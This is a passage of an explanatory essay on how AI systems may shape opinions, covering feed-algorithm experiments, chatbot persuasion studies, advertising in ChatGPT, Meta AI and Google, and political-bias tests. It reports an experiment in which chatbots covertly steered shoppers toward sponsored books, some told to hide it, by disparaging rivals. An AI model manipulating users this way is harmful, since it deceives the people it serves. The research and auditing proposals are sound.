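The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a phone case. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", while a smaller group of responses were versions of "time is a weaver".

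Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and people might also choose the river.

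Schaeffer and colleagues also show that time was an unusually favourable topic for the claim, though 80.5% of the responses in their own test still compared time to a river. They dispute that the responses form two clusters, because they found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. They also got more variety just by changing the prompt.

Two models can write the same line about a river and disagree about abortion, as Timoneda's systems did, so similar writing doesn't show that models share values. The evidence of a shared outlook comes from the political tests. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left by default, and Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences between outlets tended to rank them in a similar order.

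A person who switches from Gemma to GPT will therefore get answers about abortion that they couldn't get before, but may still read summaries of many of the same newspapers. A change in an owner's instructions affects only that owner's products and any others that use the same prompt, so a second assistant protects better against a slant that an owner orders than against one that all models learn from similar text.

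### Seven weeks on X's feed

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

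About three quarters of them had already been using the algorithmic feed. The main results come from the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed, some of whom switched while the rest stayed on it.

| After seven weeks (people who began on the chronological feed) | Stayed | Switched to the algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 points |
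| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 points |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 points |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 points |

The 4.7-point shift has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. Combining all the questions on policy and current news gives firmer evidence of a rightward shift of 0.12 standard deviations. This shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on how much they disliked the other side.

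Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants, to see what might have caused the shift. The algorithmic feed had a somewhat larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and almost the same share of liberal posts. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%.

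People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's effects last after someone turns it off, because people keep following the accounts it led them to. The explanation is plausible, and people who had switched to the algorithm had more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. But the researchers didn't switch those people back and survey them again. The evidence that the effects last comes from a different group, who had used the algorithm before the trial and might differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

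The trial ended two years before X announced that Grok would take over its ranking, so it is not direct evidence about the present system. A more recent audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found that For You still amplified right-leaning posts for every type of user tested, compared with the Following feed. For You did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts. This is hard to reconcile with Judge Davila's description of a personalised feed as a mirror, since a mirror would have shown left-leaning users more left-leaning posts.

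The tilt also predates Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016. That fits Leibniz-HBI's argument that the ranker can learn a political tilt from users' reactions.

### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. In related experiments, researchers also found no effect on attitudes when they reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources.

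Those results may be consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction. The 2020 experiment turned an algorithm off, and turning X's algorithm off had no detectable effect either; only turning it on did. Suppose an algorithm introduces someone to ten activists, and the person follows them all. A chronological feed will keep showing those ten, so three months without the algorithm may change little. The person's opinions may also have settled by then. If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments correctly measured the effect of removing an algorithm, but did not measure any effect it had when people first used it.

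The platforms may also differ. X has more political content and more political activists, and the same experiment on Facebook might find no effect in either direction. To settle the question, researchers would need Facebook users who have never used its algorithm, and they are now very rare. Both studies found that changing the feed for a few weeks or months doesn't alter party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

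But a feed designed to change hostility can do so. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reordered X's feed without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them up or down. About 1,250 people used it for ten days in 2024. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that such a change would ordinarily take about three years.

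The effect is small for any one person, and the ten-day trial can't show that it lasts. But the trial is the closest of these experiments to this risk, because a language model judged the posts, software used those judgments to reorder the feed, and people's attitudes changed.

### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots can move opinions further than feeds do, at least when someone instructs them to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved towards the model's side by 11.8 points with the newer of two GPT-4o versions,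 10.5 with GPT-4.5 and 9.1 with Grok 3.

The researchers contacted some of the GPT-4o participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A single conversation had initially produced a shift of about ten points, so roughly four points remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Giving a model information about the person made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. That is somewhat reassuring if one operator pools a person's feed, mail and purchases, although the models in the experiment had only survey answers and a few demographic details. Training mattered much more. The newer version of GPT-4o was about three points more persuasive than the older one, although the researchers thought the two were the same size. Telling models to fill their arguments with facts also worked well, but the methods that made models more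 persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about ten points, perhaps because people there had less fixed views of the candidates.

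Persuasion may not require conversation. In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) shifted attitudes on subjects such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban with written messages alone (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues got a similar result on tailoring, but found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their British experiments were far larger, which makes them the better guide to a difference of a few points.

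In both Hackenburg's and Lin's experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. An assistant that leaves one objection out of its summary of a rent control bill is doing something much milder. One such answer probably shifts opinion by far less than ten points, but people may read hundreds of them in a year. These experiments can't show whether the effects accumulate or fade between conversations.

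*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot with a reputation for sharing its owner's politics, such as Grok, may therefore persuade fewer of the people who disagree with those politics. Users who haven't noticed a chatbot's slant would not resist it in this way.

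### The weakest link

The evidence is weakest on whether a slant carries over from a model's answers to its rankings. Models that lean left on questionnaires promote posts from both the left and the right when they rank, and X's feed leaned right long before Grok labelled any posts. Khan and colleagues' work on outlet names is the best evidence that some slant carries over, but it concerns news articles. The worry about a single AI depends heavily on this carry-over. Without it, a person may still have a slanted feed and a slanted assistant, but the two slants could differ, and one might even offset the other.

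None of these experiments tested one AI influencing a person through their feed, ads and entertainment together. Their results can't simply be added up, because a 4.7-point change in the share of people with certain priorities and a ten-point change in agreement with a statement are on different scales. The effects may also overlap, since someone whose feed has already changed their views may change less in a conversation.

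## Can advertising be kept apart from advice?

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, researchers told the model to argue for a candidate or a policy. In ordinary use, a chatbot's operator is more likely to earn money by promoting products. Advertisers already pay for placement in ChatGPT and in Google's AI search, and Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the ads in their feeds. Whether the money can affect a chatbot's advice depends on which part of the system the advertising enters.

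### Four ways to advertise a pair of boots

Suppose a user asks an assistant which boots to buy for a week's hiking in the Alps, and a bootmaker has paid the operator.

A labelled ad beside the answer is the easiest form of advertising to notice. For example, the assistant might recommend three products while a box marked "sponsored" shows a fourth. The user can ignore the box or compare it with the advice, though they may not know why they got this ad rather than another.

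The bootmaker could also pay for a higher place among the recommendations. Its boots would then come first, even if every pair deserved to be on the list and every description was accurate. Without a label, a user could detect this only by knowing what order the assistant would otherwise have chosen. EU consumer law requires search services to disclose paid rankings, but legislators wrote that rule for search results, and a recommendation in the middle of a conversation may not count as a search result.

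Promotion written into an assistant's answer is harder to spot than a separate ad. An assistant recommending boots might praise the ankle support of a sponsor's pair, remark that a rival's soles "may wear quickly", and leave out the price. An ad blocker can't help because there is no separate ad to remove. The user would have to check the claims elsewhere, perhaps with a second assistant that takes no money from the same company.

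Finally, the operator can leave the answer unchanged and use the conversation to choose which ads the user sees elsewhere. The next day, the user sees an ad for boots on Instagram. They may guess that the conversation led to it, but an earlier search or a friend's post could have done the same.

### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI published its advertising rules in January 2026, before it sold any ads. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised "answer independence", meaning that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI also promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, hide conversations from advertisers and not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

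The first ads in ChatGPT appeared on 9 February 2026, for adults in the US on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans have no ads, and people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. A person looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics.

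OpenAI uses the conversation to help choose ads, but promises that the ads don't affect the AI's answers. A newspaper does something similar when it puts an ad for boots beside an article about the Alps, though it doesn't know what the reader was asking about last month.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion. Tens of thousands of advertisers were advertising on ChatGPT, in more than 40 countries. By early December the annualized figure was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but that followed a spike on Cyber Monday. Before the holidays it was $2 billion.

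OpenAI has also changed how ads work in ChatGPT. In February, OpenAI said that if several ads suited a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as sales. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a custom language model now interprets what a user wants over several messages, runs the auctions and serves the ads. In October, OpenAI introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

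A bigger change is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing in September (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise about ChatGPT's own answers, the user could get a sales pitch in a very similar conversation one click later. The Next Web (2026) warned in April that ads in dialogue form could blur the line between advertising and advice.

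### Meta AI and Muse

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise posts, short videos and ads in most regions. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The chatbot's answer need not change, because the ads appear in the feed.

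Meta said it would not put ads inside the conversations. But the only way for people to keep their chats from affecting their ads was to stop using Meta AI, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the policy gives Meta a reason to keep people talking, and that the chatbot might start nudging them to reveal more. The incentive is plausible, but Bender was raising a worry about the future and had no evidence that Meta AI does this.

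Meta says it doesn't use conversations with Meta AI about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. That list covers medical symptoms but not debt or doubts about a marriage. Meta mentions only ads, so it's unclear whether a chat about depression can affect the videos a person sees. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp affect Meta's other apps only if the user has linked the accounts.

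Meta also began to explain less about how it selects ads. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online services' terms, compared the old and new privacy policies. Instagram's new policy no longer gives details of the information Meta uses to decide which ads to show. It also lets Meta use AI conversations to personalise ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps (Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). Facebook's new policy covers the actions people ask the AI to take as well as what they write, and it drops an explanation of what shapes the feed (Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

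Meta's agent Muse has different rules. Meta says that Muse "doesn't share a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its ad systems. (The VM, or virtual machine, is the private computer in Meta's cloud that runs each person's agent.) Muse launched without ads, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*).

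The promise covers only data that Muse itself passes to ad systems. By default, Meta can still use people's interactions with Muse to train its models, though they can opt out. If Muse buys boots from an online shop, the shop may report the sale to Meta through the tools it uses to measure its own advertising. The promise also wouldn't rule out a commission on the boots, since that wouldn't require any data to reach the ad systems.

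In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Constantin calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". At launch, Meta said that by the end of the year it would introduce a confidential version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. With that version, Meta couldn't read the conversations even if it changed its policy.

Users also have to remember which product they are using. Three weeks before Muse appeared, Meta released an AI app for Macs whose privacy policy allowed it to target ads using any data people shared, including data from their business Google accounts (Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026)). Muse and Meta AI are both available in WhatsApp, so a person could mention the same holiday to both and have different rules apply to each conversation.

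### Google's AI search

Google sells ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. In late October it announced that it was extending these ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. It promised to label them clearly, and in the US it began showing ads with answers to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Brazil, Mexico and the UK were due to follow by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*).

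One AI Mode answer for shoppers in November included four sponsored placements, according to *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026). Even if Google labels all four and they don't affect the text, the user is choosing from a page that mixes advice with ads sold at auction.

Google has a strong reason to add more ads. Its search revenue growth has slowed for two quarters in a row, which the company partly attributes to AI Mode's lower ad income (Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). It is also preparing to put ads in the Gemini app and plans to use conversations there to work out when someone might want to buy something, according to Adegbola (2026), in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*.

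### What the ads pay for

Operators defend ads mainly by saying that they pay for free access. Each answer from a large model costs money, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Without ads, OpenAI would have to find the money elsewhere, allow fewer free messages or offer free users a weaker model. People who can't afford a subscription would lose most. OpenAI adds that ads help small businesses find customers.

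Consumer research cited by the marketing research company WARC suggests that about four in five users would accept ads in return for free AI tools, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. But accepting an ad in a box below an answer doesn't mean accepting a sales pitch inside the answer. Anthropic has shown that a company can offer an assistant without ads, and promoted Claude on that basis during the Super Bowl, though Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

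At $3 billion a year, ads bring OpenAI about $2.50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI aims to reach $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even with 2 billion users, that would be $50 per user, or 20 times as much. OpenAI might get there with better targeting, more countries and more ads beside the answers. If it falls short, the answers themselves will be the most valuable ad space it has left to sell.

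### Sponsored books and a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what selling that space could do. Its two experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their predictions and methods before collecting data. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the US, each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software randomly made one in five of the books on offer "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

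In January, 1,209 people used one of three services. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The second was a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but used their original descriptions. The third was the same chatbot, told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In February, another 803 people used one of two new versions of the persuasive chatbot. One had a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other was told to hide what it was doing. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

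Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether the service had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

| Service | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
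| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made a difference of 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the figure by another 34.4 points. The effect therefore came mainly from the instruction, which the model carried out through conversation. All five models followed the instruction, with no significant differences between them.

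The models' caveats about the unsponsored books and short, flat descriptions of them best predicted people's choices, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. For example, a model might call the sponsored thriller perfect for a long flight and mention that some readers find its rival slow. Praise for the sponsored books was a weaker predictor, though the models nearly always gave it. They rarely made outright false claims. Because the models picked their own tactics, Salvi and colleagues can't be sure which ones caused people to choose differently.

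People didn't seem to regret their choices much. Between 30% and 39% kept the book when offered $1 instead, with no significant difference between the five groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping the book fell by about five points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and hardly changed in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had genuinely convinced people. Another possible reason for the low regret is that the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so even a second choice was probably a good book and would cost a person much less than a second-best mortgage.

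The labels and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the reduction between zero and about 12 points, and the people who saw labels took part a few weeks after those who didn't. But even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the effect in place.

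The experiment shows that today's models will follow an instruction to promote sponsors and that most people won't notice. It doesn't show that ChatGPT, Meta AI or Google's AI Mode does this in its answers. The researchers built their own shopping service and wrote the instruction themselves, and OpenAI promises to do the opposite. Participants also shopped for only one kind of product, in one session, and didn't spend their own money. Real advertisers could match products to people, which might work better than the experiment's random sponsorship. But "nearly tripled" may overstate the chatbot's advantage over search, because people chose the products placed at the top of the search page barely more often than chance. Shops presumably wouldn't pay for a top position in real search results if it did so little.

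The results also show why an operator might be tempted. At a hypothetical commission of $1 a book, 1,000 shoppers would bring in $268 through placement alone, $407 through hidden persuasion and $612 through open persuasion. Hidden persuasion earns less than open persuasion, but people are about half as likely to notice it.

### Which safeguards would help?

Labels work best on an ad that the user can skip. The label on a box below ChatGPT's answer shows the user which words a company paid for. In the book experiment, the label marked the sponsored book, but much of the persuasion probably came from unlabelled remarks about the other books. The models sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A Sponsored Agent falls between these two cases, because the user has clicked an ad and knows that a business is involved. They may be more sceptical than the book buyers were, but it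 would take another experiment to find out.

A stronger safeguard is to keep sponsors' names and bids away from the model that writes the answers. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI says its own ad system decides which ads appear, even when an outside agency supplies the budget and bids. This keeps advertisers out of those decisions, but OpenAI still runs both the ad system and the model. The two will also be harder to separate if people can ask ChatGPT about an ad they have just seen, as OpenAI proposed in January, because the model will then need information about the ad.

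Advertising can also influence answers without any ad reaching the model. Suppose an operator tests two versions of its assistant on people whose boots have a loose sole. One version explains how to glue it, and the other adds that it may be time for a new pair. The second leads to more clicks on ads for boots. If the operator considers revenue when choosing between them, advertising has changed the advice even though the assistant and the ad system never exchanged any data. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness should rule this out, but users can't check whether it is kept. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that people without access to the training process can't tell whether a company has subtly tweaked answers to favour a product.

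Limits on reusing data restrict the use of conversations to target ads elsewhere. A blanket rule like Muse's is easier to understand than Meta AI's list of sensitive topics, and it doesn't depend on software to recognise a sensitive conversation. Encryption with a key that only the user holds is better still, because the company can't quietly start using the conversations to target ads. But these limits don't prevent promotion inside an answer. They might even encourage it, since an operator that can't use conversations to sell ads elsewhere has more reason to promote products in its answers.

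A legal ban on paid influence over answers would require every operator to do what OpenAI has promised. It would be narrower than a duty of loyalty, which would also stop an operator from favouring its own products. The ban would have to cover commissions and other payments as well as ads. Otherwise an assistant could truthfully say that ads don't affect its answers while its operator earned a 10% commission on the boots it recommends. Salvi and colleagues also suggest restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. That would be difficult to enforce, because honest advisers use some of the same techniques, such as warning people about bad products.

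Any such ban needs a way to detect violations. User satisfaction won't provide one, because people could keep trusting a chatbot while its answers got worse. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. In the book experiment, people who used chatbots were more satisfied than people who used search, even when the chatbot's answers were meant to persuade them.

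Outside researchers could run a better test by becoming advertisers. They would buy ads for a randomly chosen half of a set of similar products and ask the assistant the same shopping questions before and after. If it normally recommends a product in 20% of its answers, they would need about 1,100 answers from each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25%. They should also record how it describes competitors, since a lukewarm description of a competitor can benefit the sponsor. To test whether chats are used to choose ads, they could set up pairs of matching accounts, chat about hiking on only one of each pair, and compare the ads in their feeds.

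Neither test would show whether revenue had affected the choice between two versions of a model. To find out, an auditor would need a right to see the operator's internal records, including its instructions to the model and the results it looks at before releasing a new version.

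## What could stop one set of values from shaping everything a person sees?

An auditor who can read an operator's instructions to its model still needs a standard to compare them with, and some developers have published such standards.

### Published values

In its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, a principle cited in its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. In training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit a set of written character traits, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". It also puts similar instructions in Claude.ai's system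 prompt, and says these can make a substantial difference but aren't foolproof.

Statements like these mainly guard against an owner who wants to change a model's politics quietly. If Claude began to favour one party, employees and users could point to the commitment it had broken. The statements do much less about a slant that nobody at the company has noticed, because the developer may believe that the model already complies.

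These safeguards also have gaps. Anthropic's standards apply to its own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, so a news app running on Claude could have quite different politics. The traits also contain values of their own. One is that it isn't the model's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives", which many teachers would reject. If every developer copied that line, all assistants would share an attitude that a test for left-right bias would not detect.

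In the US, regulators might have grounds to act when a company breaks a published promise. In a 2026 statement, the Federal Trade Commission treated slanted AI outputs as a possible deception of consumers. The New Republic objects that the statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to slant its outputs is Anthropic, while xAI appears only in a footnote. If regulators held only some companies to their promises, they would introduce a slant of their own.

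### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing sides evenly by giving it pairs of requests on the same contested topic, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans'. A second model grades each pair of responses, and the score is low if, for example, one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other has a few bullet points. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

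Anthropic also counted how often a response acknowledged the opposing view, and even the best model, Opus 4.1, did so 46% of the time. Two essays arguing opposite sides can therefore be equally good and equally one-sided, which is fair to both parties but does little for a user who asks for only one.

OpenAI's test for political bias has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. An answer scores higher if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents opinions as the model's own, covers one side more fully or refuses without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, and all the models gave more biased answers to angry liberal questions than to angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that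 fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any political bias. But most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so it is hard to tell from that figure how often the political ones are slanted.

Web search is the test's largest omission for judging how an AI mediates what a person sees. OpenAI left it out because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. The test therefore covers how ChatGPT words an answer but not which articles the answer draws on.

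Scores have since risen slightly. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports that the company gave its three newest models 99% in October. The machine-run site could not find how many pairs Anthropic used for that result or who graded them. In the site's own small re-test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. The two results are compatible, but the test can no longer show which model is more even-handed if they all score 99%.

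#### Why outsiders get different results

Outside tests have produced less favorable results. In a study that Stanford GSB describes, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans. One of the researchers writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the raters judged Grok the most left-wing. In a Washington Post test covered by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning answers in 80% of cases. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, according to Jewish World Review, which republished the article.

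In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in the US midterms and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Among answers that picked a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT recommended a Democrat in 1,082 of 1,437 answers, or 75%, and Grok a Republican in 952 of 1,437, or 66%. Convovo used the developers' interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

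Grok came out as even-handed, left-wing or Republican, depending on the test. This is partly because the three tests used different versions of it, but they also measured different things: whether a model will argue either side on request, how its usual answers sound to the public, and what it picks when it has to choose. A model that argues either side on request could still favor one when it has to choose.

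Forced choices are rare in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) sampled 250,000 conversations and found requests for voting advice in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters know least about those contests, and a test built on abortion and immigration may miss a slant in the advice they get on them.

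The graders are another weakness. Both companies used one of their own models. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement doesn't prove the grades are accurate, because models from different companies could share a slant and agree that a slanted answer is neutral. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Human raters of mixed politics, as in the Stanford study, cost more but are less likely to share the models' blind spots.

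### Three kinds of pluralism

An alternative to a neutral model is one that handles many views well. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. In a city, for example, 60% of people might want to cap rents, 30% might oppose a cap and 10% might want the city to build more housing instead.

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Everyone who asks about rents would read about the rent cap, the objections to it and the building programme.

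A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. A tenant preparing for a debate on rent caps could ask for the best case against them and get one that a landlord would endorse.

In distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the spread of views in some population. Over many conversations, 60% of its answers would favour the cap, 30% would oppose it and 10% would suggest building.

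These differ a great deal for a single reader. Someone who asks the distributional model once gets one view. If they ask five times and each answer is an independent draw, they have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of never seeing the case against the cap. The same approach works much better for a feed, because a reader who sees 20 posts about rents, drawn in those proportions, has less than a 0.1% chance of missing that case.

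For a written answer, Overton pluralism offers the most protection against an unnoticed slant or a user's own habits. But somebody must decide what counts as reasonable and so belongs in W(x). An owner who wanted to hide the building programme could leave it out of the set, and the model would still count as Overton-pluralistic. Distributional pluralism replaces that judgement with a survey, but somebody must then choose whom to survey. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any claim of distributional pluralism should state whether the reference is the whole population, a country or a subgroup. A survey of tenants in the city centre would give very different results from a survey of voters across the country.

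Developers can train for each kind of pluralism. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), methods for steerable pluralism include reward models fitted to particular people or groups. In an earlier system for Overton pluralism by Feng and colleagues, a general model drew on several models of particular communities, and another model merged their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the range of views directly. That is simpler and avoids a merging model that could shorten or soften views it is biased against, but the output then depends entirely on what one model learned.

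It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed different organisations' decision policies. In one domain, models made about equally accurate decisions even though their reasoning matched the policy to very different degrees. Similarly, a model might write a convincing conservative essay but still apply other values when it picks five articles for someone to read.

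### Settings the user controls

*Reflections and New Directions* counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly argued in 2023 that the default should be as neutral as possible and that users should then adjust it, because "neutral" means different things to different people. However, adjustments that users request narrow what they see to a very different degree than adjustments the software makes unasked.

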